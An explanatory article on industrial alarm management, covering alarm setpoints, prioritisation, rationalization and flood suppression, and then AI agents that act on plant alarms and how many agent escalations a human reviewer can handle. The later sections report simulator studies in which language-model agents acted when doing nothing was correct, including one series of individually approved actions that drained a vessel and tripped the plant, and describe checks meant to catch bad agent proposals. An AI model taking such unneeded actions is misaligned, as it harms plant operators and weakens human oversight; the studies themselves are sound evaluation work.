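*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group wrote after the Buncefield explosion, applies this to several tanks. One is 24 metres across and receives up to 1,100 cubic metres of fuel an hour. Its cross-section is π × 12² ≈ 452 square metres, so the level rises by up to 1,100 / 452 ≈ 2.43 metres an hour, or about 4 centimetres a minute. The walls are 22 metres high, but its floating roof needs 1.6 metres of clearance, so the tank counts as overfull at 20.4 metres.

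This tank has no automatic trip, so the operator has to stop the flow. The company timed its staff in emergency exercises and adopted a cautious figure of ten minutes for all its tanks. In ten minutes the level rises 0.4 metres, so the latest useful alarm level is 20.4 − 0.4 = 20.0 metres. The company then worked downwards in further ten-minute steps:

| Level | What happens there | Time to overflow at full flow |
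|---|---|---|
| 18.8 m | A message tells staff to prepare to stop the transfer | 40 minutes |
| 19.2 m | The tank is full for normal purposes and staff stop the transfer | 30 minutes |
| 19.6 m | The high-level alarm goes off | 20 minutes |
| 20.0 m | A second high-level alarm, on an independent device, goes off | 10 minutes |
| 20.4 m | The tank is overfull | None |

The top 1.2 metres, about 540 cubic metres, stay empty in normal use. A company that wants to store more fuel will therefore be tempted to assume a quicker response.

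The operator must notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out within the ten minutes. Closing a valve from the control room may take moments, but sending someone across the site to turn a valve by hand takes much longer. The guidance warns that people who know the plant well often find the right response obvious and allow too little time for it. It recommends considering new operators and experienced ones who have never seen the alarm. If a new operator takes 15 minutes to stop the flow after the alarm at 20.0 metres, the tank overflows for the last five minutes and spills about 90 cubic metres of fuel.

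The fill rate matters just as much. If the pipeline company later raises the flow by half, to 1,650 cubic metres an hour, an alarm at the same setting leaves less than seven minutes. That is too late, because the alarm would now have to sound by about 19.8 metres to be useful.

On a tank with an automatic trip, the operator's alarm has to go off before the trip acts. In another of the group's examples, with a similar fill rate, the trip needs two minutes to stop the flow, so it acts 8 centimetres below the overflow level. The operator's alarm allows five more minutes, so it goes off 20 centimetres below the trip level. Both margins are minimums, since the liquid may surge during filling or expand as it warms.

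An alarm can also come too early. The Energy Institute points out that the operator may acknowledge it, put it off and then forget it. If the alarm level is too close to the normal level, ordinary fluctuations will set it off. The right setting is therefore above the highest normal level but low enough that the operator still has time to act.

Sometimes no alarm setting gives the operator enough time to respond. A small drum might overflow four minutes after its outlet closes, when the operator needs ten minutes to respond. The alarm would have to sound six minutes before the outlet closed, so the drum needs an automatic trip, a slower inflow or a larger vessel instead.

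### Ranking alarms by consequence and time

IEC 62682, as ABB quotes it, bases an alarm's priority on the seriousness of the consequences and the allowable response time. Many plants put the two into a grid. Here is an invented one:

| Consequence if nobody acts | More than 30 minutes | 11 to 30 minutes | 10 minutes or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: some wasted product or a cheap repair | Low | Low | Medium |
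| Serious: damaged equipment or a unit shutdown | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe: people could be badly hurt | Medium | High | Critical |

Four alarms show how it works. The first two come from the tanks already described, and the others are invented.

| Alarm | Consequence | Time | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tank at 20.0 m, with no automatic trip | Severe: fuel overflows and may explode | 10 minutes | Critical |
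| Filling tank at 85%, with a trip at 95% | Serious: the trip stops the flow and upsets the unit | 10 minutes | High |
| Cooling fan stopped on a large motor | Serious: the motor overheats | 20 minutes | Medium |
| Additive tank nearly empty | Minor: one batch needs reblending | 2 hours | Low |

The fuel tank's earlier alarm, at 19.6 metres, has the same consequence but leaves 20 minutes to respond, so it ranks as high rather than critical. If the team had assumed that the filling tank's trip would fail, that alarm would have moved from high to critical. A single assumption in the alarm philosophy can change the rank of hundreds of alarms.

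An alarm becomes more urgent as the time left to respond shrinks, but only while the operator can still do something. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate wants every high-priority alarm to leave enough time for effective action. That rules out giving high priority to an alarm that goes off at the same moment as the shutdown it reports, because the operator can no longer prevent the shutdown.

A grid is one of four methods in EEMUA's guide, which the Energy Institute summarises. In the guide's version, the team scores each alarm for the hazard and for the time available, then multiplies the two scores. This is quick but can produce odd ties. If both scores run from one to five, a possible explosion with hours to spare scores 5 × 1 = 5, the same as a trivial fault that needs attention at once. Another method adds up the safety, environmental and financial consequences, and a third uses only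 the worst of them. In the fourth, the team works through flowcharts. An advantage of a grid with words in its cells is that the team can check whether the answer for each combination makes sense.

Whichever method a site uses, priority sets the order in which operators deal with alarms. Even low-priority alarms need a response, and any that operators can safely ignore should not be alarms.

### How many alarms should have each priority

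The usual recommendation is about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high. Some sites add a very small class above these. ABB puts it at less than 1% of alarms, and the Energy Institute reports that EEMUA suggests about 20 critical alarms in total, few enough for operators to practise the response to each.

The IChemE Safety Centre and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate apply these percentages to the alarms that go off, not to those configured in the control system. If only 5% of a plant's configured alarms are high priority but one of them chatters all day, most of the alarms the operator hears may be high priority. Milford Haven's 87% was a share of configured alarms, so it is not directly comparable with the 5% target, though it seems too high by any count.

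At the target rate of 144 alarms a day, 5% is about seven high-priority alarms, or roughly one every three hours. Actual plants have far more. The Energy Institute's briefing note *Alarm handling* (2011) gives typical shares of 25% low, 40% medium and 35% high priority, using data from Matrikon, a company that sold alarm software. The note lists the same shares for oil and gas, petrochemicals, power and other industries, so they are probably one rough estimate applied to all four. It also puts the average oil and gas plant at 1,200 alarms a day. If 35% of those were high priority, an operator would receive about 420 high-priority alarms a day, nearly 60 times the recommended number.

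A high-priority label helps only when few alarms have it. Suppose 60 alarms arrive in a few minutes and one needs immediate action. If 5% are high priority, the operator has three to check first. If 87% are, the operator has 52 to check first, and the ranking barely helps. Even a rare, colour-coded alarm can get a slow response, as one did at Toledo.

The percentages are useful for checking a team's rankings, but they make a poor quota. Too many high-priority alarms can mean that the team ranked them wrongly or, as the IChemE Safety Centre notes, that the plant is grossly unsafe. Relabelling the alarms in an unsafe plant would hide the problem. A team that has used its grid honestly and ends up with 9% high-priority alarms should look for a reason before changing any ranks.

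### Recording the reasons and controlling changes

The team records its decisions in a master alarm database. Mina Abdullah's holds 30 to 35 items for each alarm, but a few of them do most of the work. An entry for the fuel tank's second high-level alarm might look like this, with the causes and actions invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Level has reached 20.0 m |
| Likely causes | Staff did not stop the transfer at 19.2 m, or the main gauge has stuck |
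| Consequence | Fuel overflows and may explode |
| Operator's action | Close the inlet valve and tell the pipeline company to stop pumping |
| Time available | 10 minutes at 1,100 cubic metres an hour |
| Priority | Critical |
| Reason for the level | Ten-minute response from timed exercises, during which the level rises 0.4 m |

At Solvay, an operator who receives an alarm can call up its cause, consequence, corrective action and allowable time on the screen. The record is just as useful years later, when an engineer who wants to raise the flow to the fuel tank can see that the alarm level depends on a flow of 1,100 cubic metres an hour and must change too. Without the last line of the table, the engineer could mistake 20.0 metres for an arbitrary round number.

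Changes to alarms need approval, and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate wants the system to accept a change only after someone has entered who is responsible, why they are making it and, if it is temporary, how long it should last. The agency would let operators adjust some less important alarms themselves but require special authorisation for critical ones. *Avoid the Domino Effect* also suggests comparing the running control system with the database from time to time. Any difference is either an unauthorised change or a mistake in the records.

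### Results from real sites

Several sites have published figures from before and after a review, but most of these come from companies with something to sell. ABB carried out the work it describes at an Egyptian gas plant. *Honeywell's alarm management software radically reduces alarm loads at SMC* is marketing material about the Salalah Methanol plant in Oman. *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery*, an article about Irving Oil in the trade magazine Automation World, features a software product. The Solvay report comes from the plant's own engineers, but it promotes the exida and Emerson products they used.

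| Site | Work done | Alarms per ten minutes, before and after | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrochemical plant, 1990s | Removed 25% of alarms and changed 15% | 10 to about 7 | Energy Institute, citing research for HSE |
| Gas plant, Egypt | Review and new alarm design | 400 to 8 | ABB |
| Salalah Methanol | Reviewed the 60 worst alarms and adapted others to the operating mode | 48 to 8 | Honeywell |
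| Mina Abdullah, one group of units | Review workshops | Over 75 per operator to about 2.5 | Al-Mutairi and colleagues |
| Solvay, Pasadena | Reviewed about 9,000 alarms | 84% lower | Scofield and colleagues |
| Irving Oil, two units | Reviewed over 4,000 measurement and equipment points and removed 35% of configured alarms | 45% lower | Automation World |

The Mina Abdullah figures are converted from the refinery's report that alarms fell more than thirtyfold, from over 450 an hour for each operator.

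The reductions are large, and at least some of them are probably real. But none of the four sites with a final rate reached the target of one alarm per ten minutes, and none clearly got below two, the highest manageable average. Some of the figures may cover several operators, in which case each operator's alarm rate would be lower than the figure.

Alarms might also have fallen for other reasons. Mina Abdullah's new units had only just finished commissioning, when faults are common and engineers are still fixing them, so some alarms would have disappeared without any review. Companies also rarely publish their failures. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a review can achieve than of what a typical plant should expect.

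Reducing alarms is also only a means to better plant operation, and there is less evidence that operation improves. ABB reports that unplanned shutdowns at the Egyptian plant fell from 25 a year to six, worth an estimated $2 million a year in extra production. This is the most useful result of the group because it measures plant performance directly, but ABB does not separate the effect of the alarm changes from that of other changes. At Solvay, staff had left the alarm horn switched off since commissioning because it sounded so often, and equipment sometimes shut down without anyone noticing. After the review, they turned the horn back on. The plant also earned its insurer's top rating for risk management, which lowered its premium.

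Researchers have also tried to judge the alarms that remain. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, a study of an alkylation plant before and after its review, scores messages on how informative they are and whether operators can act on them. Such scores are closer to the purpose of rationalization than alarm counts are, since a plant can halve its alarms by deleting ones that operators need.

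### How reviews go wrong

The most common obstacle may be fear. According to *Avoid the Domino Effect*, many teams are afraid to remove an existing alarm because "it was obviously put there for a reason". They also have an incentive to keep it, because after an accident investigators can easily find out who deleted an alarm that would have given warning, while nobody will be blamed for keeping one of the thousands of alarms that hid an important one. Writing down the reason for each alarm helps, because the team can then argue about the reason instead of the person who wants to delete the alarm. It also helps if operators, engineers and safety specialists decide together.

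Similar pressure pushes priorities upwards. The person responsible for a compressor will consider its alarms important, and ranking them high has no downside for that person. At Solvay, a majority of alarms had been "critical" by default since the plant opened. A grid makes it harder to inflate priorities, because anyone who wants a higher rank has to claim a worse consequence or less time to respond, and the rest of the team can challenge the claim. Hunter and colleagues begin their review method by checking whether the alarms in the highest class belong there.

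Teams that overcome the fear can then remove too much. Someone with a target to meet may delete an alarm because it duplicates another, without asking how operators use it. The Energy Institute gives the example of an alarm that looks redundant but comes early in a certain kind of upset, so experienced operators have learned to treat it as a cue to check for other symptoms. Raising an alarm's setpoint makes it go off less often, but its message may remain unclear and the response to it undefined. In some plants the alarms are accurate, but the process keeps drifting outside its limits because the automatic controls are badly adjusted. Deleting alarms there would give operators less warning without making the plant more stable.

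Even a good review goes out of date as the plant changes. Yokogawa's *Why Manage Alarms?* quotes John Wilkinson and Debbie Lucas of HSE, who wrote that a company can never treat a single review as enough and has to keep improving its alarms, as it would with quality. Yokogawa sells alarm systems and benefits from repeat business, but the two HSE specialists do not, and the fuel tank shows why they are right, since one change in pumping rate made its alarm useless.

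### Starting with the worst alarms

Actual alarm reviews go faster than a simple estimate for a large plant would suggest. If six people spent five minutes on each of Mina Abdullah's 200,000 alarm points, they would use about 100,000 hours of staff time, or roughly 60 working years. Solvay's team reviewed 9,000 alarms by meeting twice a month for six months. Each meeting lasted no more than five and a half hours, so the team met for at most 66 hours, or about 26 seconds per alarm. The team presumably dealt with similar alarms in groups and did some of the work between meetings. Irving Oil reviewed more than 4,000 points in seven weeks, or about four minutes each if the team worked full days.

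Even at these speeds, a plant can benefit before it has reviewed every alarm. At the petrochemical plant in the table, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. Snelgar (2015), in *Implementing Industry Best Practice Alarm Management*, an engineering dissertation, investigated the worst alarms at a coal-fired power plant, including those from a fire pump and a coal conveyor's weighing instrument. Snelgar estimated that fixing them could cut the alarm rate by 40%, though such projections can be optimistic. The petrochemical plant's alarm rate fell by only 26%, so it probably did not fix most of its nine.

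The IChemE Safety Centre suggests testing proposed alarm changes before making them, by taking the log for the past month or year and working out what the operator would have received with the changes in place. If removing the ten worst alarms would have brought the rate close to the target, the full review can wait. The centre makes an exception for plants whose priorities are badly wrong, which should go straight to a full review. Correcting those priorities one alarm at a time can do harm, because for months a high-priority colour will mean one thing on the reviewed alarms and another on the rest.

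A list of the most frequent alarms also leaves out the critical ones, which usually go off least often. An alarm that has been silent for five years won't appear on it, even if its setpoint gives the operator two minutes to do a ten-minute job. A site with little money can therefore start with two short lists, one of the most frequent alarms and one of the critical alarms. Using Hunter and colleagues' check, which takes 15 minutes per alarm, a team could cover 20 critical alarms in about five hours.

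## Preventing and reducing alarm floods

Plants rationalize alarms one at a time, so a plant can review every alarm well and still have floods. When a large gas compressor stops, for example, the pressure and flow at its outlet fall within seconds, and gas backs up at its inlet. Reactors downstream lose their gas supply, and their temperatures start to drift. Dozens of measurements cross their limits, and each sets off an alarm. These alarms would each be useful on an ordinary day, but here nearly all of them result from the same event.

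Engineers can adjust individual alarms, hide those that are irrelevant in the current situation, or combine related ones. Each method withholds information from the operator, so it can also hide an alarm that matters.

### Deadbands and delays

A deadband is the distance a reading must move back inside the limit before the alarm clears. A high alarm with limit *L* and deadband *h* comes on when the reading reaches *L* and clears only when it falls below *L* − *h*. An on-delay keeps the alarm off until the reading has stayed past the limit for a set time.

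The filling tank from the opening example has its high-level alarm at 85%. Suppose the surface is choppy and the control system reads the level every five seconds:

| Time | Level | Limit only | 1-point deadband | 10-second on-delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 84.6% | Off | Off | Off |
| 5 s | 85.2% | New alarm | New alarm | Off |
| 10 s | 84.7% | Off | On | Off |
| 15 s | 85.3% | New alarm | On | Off |
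| 20 s | 84.5% | Off | On | Off |
| 25 s | 85.1% | New alarm | On | Off |
| 30 s | 85.4% | On | On | Off |
| 35 s | 85.6% | On | On | New alarm |
| 40 s | 85.3% | On | On | On |
| 45 s | 84.8% | Off | On | Off |
| 50 s | 85.2% | New alarm | On | Off |
| 55 s | 83.8% | Off | Off | Off |

With only a limit, the operator hears four alarms in under a minute. Either remedy cuts that to one, but the on-delay gives the warning 30 seconds later. An off-delay, which keeps the alarm active until the reading has stayed within the limit for a set time, would also produce a single alarm here without delaying it.

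A deadband that is too wide creates a standing alarm. If a pressure normally sits at 9.6 bar and its alarm comes on at 10 bar, a deadband of 0.5 bar keeps the alarm on until the pressure drops below 9.5 bar, which may not happen for days.

An on-delay leaves the operator less time to respond. ISA-18.2 suggests starting values of 15 seconds for flow and pressure and 60 seconds for level and temperature, which engineers then adjust. In the large fuel tank described earlier, the level rises about 4 centimetres in 60 seconds, so an engineer can make up for the delay by setting the alarm 4 centimetres lower. In a small drum that overflows four minutes after its outlet closes, the same delay uses a quarter of the available time.

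Alarm logs can show where these settings would help. Guy measured the time between each alarm, its acknowledgement and its return to normal, and estimated that suppressing, tuning or repairing the alarms identified this way could cut alarm rates by 30%. But deadbands and delays do little to reduce the main part of a compressor flood, because the measurements behind those alarms cross their limits and stay there.

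### Shelving

Shelving suits a nuisance alarm that the operator already understands, such as one from a faulty sensor that a technician will replace that afternoon. The operator hides the alarm for a chosen period, after which it returns automatically. Without a time limit, the operator might forget the alarm, and the next shift might not know that it is hidden.

The time limit on shelving doesn't protect against a bad decision. At Toledo, the gas plant tower overflowed three minutes after an operator shelved its alarms, so even a 15-minute limit would have brought them back too late. Shelving also works poorly once a flood has started, since the operator has to judge and hide the alarms one by one.

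### Alarms that depend on the operating state

Many alarms are useful only while equipment is running. Low lubricating-oil pressure can wreck a running compressor's bearings, but it is normal once the compressor and its oil pump have stopped. With state-based suppression, the control system detects whether the compressor is running, starting or stopped, and hides the alarms that engineers have marked as expected in that state.

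This is probably the most effective way to shrink a flood that follows a shutdown. In the ethylene plant simulator described earlier, such alarms removed nearly all of the flood but barely changed the flaring.

The main danger of hiding alarms based on equipment state is that the control system may detect the wrong state. If a faulty signal shows a running compressor as stopped, the system hides the low-oil alarm when the operator needs it. At Milford Haven, the control system similarly showed a shut valve as open.

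Engineers can reduce the risk of wrongly hiding alarms by requiring two independent signs that the compressor has stopped, such as motor current and shaft speed. Suppose each sign wrongly shows "stopped" 1% of the time while the compressor runs. Logic that uses one sign then hides alarms wrongly 1% of the time, but logic that needs both does so only 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%). However, requiring both signs also makes suppression fail more often when it should work. If each sign wrongly shows "running" after 1% of stops, the two-sign logic leaves the flood in place after about 2% of them. For most alarms, this is better than wrongly hiding them, because the operator can still see that something is wrong.

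The logic also has to end the suppression in time. The low-oil alarm must be active before the compressor restarts, so the logic should restore it on the start command rather than on a later speed reading. Engineers should suppress only the alarms that the equipment's state explains. A stopped compressor explains low pressure at its outlet but not high pressure, which would be a separate problem.

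### Groups, first alarms and overview displays

When several alarms usually have one cause, the control system can show them as a group. A single message, "low gas flow to reactors", can replace seven separate ones, with the details a click away. After acknowledging the group, the operator might not notice if an eighth reactor loses its gas, so the group should sound again whenever a new alarm is added.

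Another option, often called first-out, is to show only the first alarm of a set. A compressor trip can set off alarms for oil pressure, vibration and motor current within a second or two, and the first is the best clue to the cause. But on-delays can change the order. If oil pressure falls first but its alarm has a 15-second delay, an undelayed vibration alarm five seconds later will appear first, and the operator will start looking for a mechanical fault. To avoid this, the control system should rank the alarms by when each measurement crossed its limit.

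An overview display shows the main flows, levels and pressures of a whole unit on one screen, so the operator can see what is happening without piecing it together from a list of alarms. It doesn't remove any alarms. Milford Haven's operators had no such screen. Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, has similar displays for its accelerator control room. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) advises designers to serve the operators first and give engineers and physicists separate tools or optional layers, because a screen designed for everyone becomes harder to use. An overview can mislead if it depends on a faulty instrument, so it should show measurements that operators can check against each other, such as the flow into a vessel, the flow out and the level.

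### An illustration: one compressor trip

Here is an invented log of the first ten minutes after a compressor trip:

| Step | Alarms removed | Alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | – | 60 |
| Deadbands stop repeats from three noisy measurements | 14 | 46 |
| Delays remove alarms that last only a few seconds | 8 | 38 |
| State-based suppression hides what is normal for a stopped compressor | 22 | 16 |
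| The first alarm stands for six from the trip itself | 5 | 11 |
| One group alarm replaces seven for low gas flow to the reactors | 6 | 5 |

The operator now sees these five alarms:

- The compressor has tripped, and low oil pressure came first.
- Gas flow to the reactors is low.
- Pressure is high at the compressor's inlet.
- The level is high in the drum that catches liquid ahead of the compressor.
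- A cooling-water pump has stopped in another part of the plant.

The last alarm is unrelated to the compressor, and it would have been one of 60 entries in the raw log. The average in the 2004 study of simulator training was 49 seconds per alarm. At that rate, five alarms take about four minutes and 60 take 49 minutes. If the state detection failed, the 22 suppressed alarms would return and the operator would have 27, nearly three times the usual limit for the first ten minutes after an upset.

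Real plants report large reductions too. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) describes a project at the Rompetrol refinery that used software from the supplier Emerson. But a cut in total alarms could come mostly from chattering alarms on quiet days, so it doesn't show how many alarms an operator there would get after a compressor trip.

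### What the standards require when a plant hides alarms

ISA-18.2 requires a control system that hides alarms to show operators a list of the hidden ones and keep a record of them, whether an operator shelved them, the design suppressed them or maintenance staff took them out of service. Shelving must have a time limit. Sites must also restrict who can shelve "highly managed" alarms, which get extra controls, for example because safety depends on them. IEC 62682 takes much the same approach.

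These rules make a forgotten alarm easier to find, but someone still has to read the list, and shift handover is an obvious time to do it. Operators also can't use the rules to decide whether hiding a particular alarm is wise. A site that relies on an alarm to prevent a major accident has good reason to exclude that alarm from shelving and automatic suppression.

Priorities can also hide alarms. The refrigeration plant for a particle detector at Fermilab uses deadbands, delays and shelving in line with ISA-18.2, according to *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025). The plant texts critical alarms to the coordinator on duty at any hour, but holds messages about non-critical ones until business hours. This lets people sleep, but if someone has wrongly ranked an alarm as non-critical, a message from Friday evening may not arrive until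 Monday.

### Software that looks for the cause

State-based suppression handles only situations that engineers planned for. Researchers have therefore tried to work out the cause of a flood from the alarms themselves.

Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris (2021), in *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals*, treat the fault as something nobody can observe directly and the alarms as evidence of it. They simulate each known fault many times, varying its size and the sensor noise, and a program learns how likely each fault is to produce each alarm. A simplified version of the diagnosis is

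*P*(fault | alarms) ∝ *P*(fault) × *P*(alarm 1 | fault) × *P*(alarm 2 | fault) × …

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a compressor trip and a cooling failure are equally likely. The trip produces low outlet pressure with probability 0.5 and low flow with probability 0.4, while the cooling failure produces them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. After both alarms, the products are 0.20 and 0.02, so the chance of a compressor trip is 0.20 / 0.22, or about 91%. If a high-temperature alarm follows, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, the chance drops to 59%.

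The third alarm might mean that both faults are present, but the method assumes that faults occur one at a time. The full model also includes the probability of moving from one fault to another, which is small under that assumption. On the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use for such tests, the method identified causes accurately even from short parts of the alarm sequence. The method can name only faults on its list, and such a list probably would not have included Toledo's combination of a bypass, a closed outlet and a tower upset.

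Other methods try to learn which alarms lead to which. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) builds a model from the times when alarms start, clear and are acknowledged. *LMT* (2026) also uses the wording of the alarm messages. In one simulated process, it linked feed problems to later reactor alarms, and distillation column problems to safety shutdowns.

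Timing alone can mislead these methods. If one fault always sets off a pressure alarm after 15 seconds and a temperature alarm after 60, the pressure alarm will appear to cause the temperature alarm. The survey *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) describes combining the statistics with knowledge of how information and energy flow through the plant, which can rule out some false links.

### AI agents that act on alarms

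Since 2025, researchers have tested language-model agents that read alarms, diagnose the fault and choose a response. The most detailed comparison, *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), uses a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. The plant has 22 alarms, eight control loops, five pumps with spares and 11 automatic protective functions.

The agent can change targets, reduce production, start a spare pump or operate some auxiliary equipment, but it can't override the protections. The researchers compared several ways of checking its proposals before the plant carried them out. One called the same language model a second time to judge the proposal. Another simulated the next 30 minutes. A rule-based check required the agent to cite evidence, name the hazard, stay within its authority and follow procedure.

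Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. With agents that decided mainly when something new happened, it stopped this often:

| Language model | No check | Second model | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

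Most of the benefit came from having an agent at all. The checks mattered most for the weakest model. The researchers ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance. In a separate test, the rules blocked only 12 of 20 proposals they should have rejected.

Checking mattered more when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as a fault lasted. The plant then stopped nine times without a check and five times with either the rules or the simulation. In one scenario, the unchecked agent lowered the target level of a leaking drum, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened.

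The simulated plant also paused while the agent was deciding. The average decision took from eight seconds to almost seven minutes, depending on the model and the check. If nobody acted, the plant stopped 6.9 minutes after one of the pumps failed, so the slowest combination of model and check would have answered just as the plant was stopping. The simulation check also had the advantage of an exact copy of the plant, which no real plant has.

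*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) compared agents with conventional automation on the Tennessee Eastman process. The model chose an action when a new alarm came in or at a two-hourly check. The plant tripped in only three of 156 runs with agents, which covered four configurations and models from three families. But it never tripped in 39 runs with conventional advanced control or in 39 with a nine-rule script. The conventional control also produced more.

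The models' final diagnosis named the correct cause in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the script. Their main weakness was a lack of restraint. They acted in 40 of the 60 runs where the correct response was to do nothing, even though their instructions called for restraint and a forecast showed what would happen if they waited. Most of these actions did no serious harm, but one series drained a vessel and tripped the plant. Each action in that series had passed a safety check, which looked at one action at a time over six hours.

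*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in a simulated mixing unit, where a separate program had already identified the fault. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs, while the older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51. GPT-4o-mini always switched on the equipment it needed, but it sometimes also switched on the main pump when that pump was worn.

An agent that acts on every alarm, much like an operator with too many alarms, is not separating those that need a response from the rest. For plants that already have good automatic control, these results favour using agents first to diagnose faults and suggest actions. All three studies used simulators, and *OperAItor* and the mixing study used small or inexpensive models, so stronger models may do better. None tested an agent against the thousands of alarms configured on a large refinery's console.

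Companies have begun to sell such systems. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announced a product for the petrochemical company Borouge International. In September 2026, Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* described four agents that help plant staff find and fix problems. One of the agents looks for unusual behaviour before ordinary alarms go off. An earlier warning is still an interruption, so a plant would need to review these messages as carefully as its alarms.

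Neither the announcements nor the research shows that a language-model agent routinely acts on alarms in a working plant. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents of all kinds. Three-quarters described prototypes or early validation, and only about eight gave evidence of deployment. Companies may use agents without publishing the results, but the public evidence that agents can handle alarms has so far come from simulators.

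## Calculating how many escalations from AI agents a reviewer can handle

AI agents that write code or buy supplies also interrupt people with escalations, which are requests that a human reviewer decide, approve or investigate something. A company with many agents can manage escalations much as a plant manages its alarms, by deciding which ones should reach the reviewer, ranking them and limiting how many arrive. The limit is called an escalation budget, and it is the number per hour that the system's designers aim not to exceed for each reviewer.

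No published work seems to apply the target rates in EEMUA 191 or ISA-18.2 to agents' requests, so applying the method to agents is an inference from plant practice. Vyas and Mercangöz follow ISA-18.2 for alarms that a simulated plant sends to an agent, rather than for requests that an agent sends to a person. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of AI alerts in a time-critical task, cites ISA-18.2. Other authors have reached parts of the same method through queueing theory or research on fatigue.

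### Which requests should reach the reviewer

Under IEC 62682, an alarm has to call for a timely response from the operator. A similar test for escalations has two parts: the reviewer can do something that the agent cannot or may not do, and the answer changes what happens. Here are five invented messages:

| Message | Can the reviewer do something the agent can't or may not? | Does the answer change what happens? | Where it belongs |
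|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent asks to run the tests on its own copy of the code | No | Yes | A standing permission |
| A purchasing agent asks for approval of an order that has shipped and can't go back | Yes, only the reviewer may approve it | No | The spending record |
| A coding agent reports that its last release charges some customers twice, and asks to undo it | Yes, the agent may not change the live system | Yes | The reviewer |
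| A purchasing agent asks to order pumps for €62,000, above its €50,000 limit | Yes, the agent may not spend that much | Yes | The reviewer |
| A coding agent asks to erase old order records to finish an upgrade, and can't find a backup | Yes, the agent may not delete records | Yes | The reviewer |

Someone should still find out why the agent placed the shipped order before asking for approval. But that is a fault to fix during working hours, and an approval request is a poor way to report it.

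A standing permission that covers only that copy of the code permanently removes the question about tests, but people often grant much broader ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, nearly half of active command-line users had created a standing permission by June 2026. Many of these permissions let the agent run almost any command. A tired user who wants the questions to stop is in much the same position as an operator who shelves an alarm.

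*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to AI agents in customer service. It counts a question as valuable only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. In the paper's example, one agent wastes a question by asking a customer to confirm the only order on the account, while another proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve. These criteria mostly concern missing information. A purchasing agent can know everything about an order and still lack the authority to place it, so a test for escalations also has to cover permission.

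Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Uncertainty alone seems a weak reason to escalate. If an agent doubts that some software works, and the reviewer would have to test it to find out, the agent may as well run the test itself.

### Ranking the requests that remain

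The grid that plants use for alarms also works for the three requests that passed:

| Request | If nobody answers | Time available | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the faulty release | Serious: more customers pay twice | 10 minutes | High |
| Order the pumps | Serious: the quote lapses and a production line stands idle | 25 minutes | Medium |
| Erase the old records | Minor: the upgrade waits | 1 day | Low |

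The result looks odd because wrongly approving the lowest-priority request would do permanent damage. Alarms rarely have this problem. A tank keeps filling if the operator does nothing, but an agent waiting for permission to erase records does no harm until someone approves the request.

Escalations therefore need two ratings. The harm from a delay determines the order in which the reviewer takes them, and the harm from a wrong answer determines how carefully the reviewer checks them. The records can wait until tomorrow, but checking them should take 20 minutes rather than two. This assumes that the agent waits for an answer, which depends on how its designers handle unanswered requests.

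### The budget formula

Solving EEMUA's workload formula for the rate gives a budget:

escalations per hour = share of time set aside × 60 / minutes per decision

If a reviewer can spend 30% of the working day on escalations and each one takes six minutes on average, the reviewer can handle 0.30 × 60 / 6 = 3 an hour, or 24 in an eight-hour day. The six minutes should include reading the request, checking the facts, deciding, and returning to the interrupted work.

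The plant target of about one alarm every ten minutes is six an hour. At six minutes each, six escalations would take 36 minutes, or 60% of this reviewer's time, which is twice the amount set aside. The highest manageable plant rate, 12 an hour, would require 72 minutes of review every hour, which is impossible for one reviewer. For a reviewer whose decisions take 30 seconds, the plant target would be far too strict, since 18 minutes is enough for 36 decisions. The plant target therefore can't be reused for AI escalations, but the method of calculating a limit can, because it needs only two local measurements.

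| Minutes per decision | 10% of time | 30% of time | 60% of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 an hour | 9 an hour | 18 an hour |
| 6 | 1 an hour | 3 an hour | 6 an hour |
| 15 | 0.4 an hour | 1.2 an hour | 2.4 an hour |
| 30 | 0.2 an hour | 0.6 an hour | 1.2 an hour |

Neither 30% nor six minutes comes from research. The share is a management decision about what else the reviewer has to do, and the time per request depends on the kind of request. The *Singapore Consensus* describes how Amazon's agent service separates simple confirmations from cases in which a person has to change the details or add context. These two kinds of request almost certainly take different amounts of time.

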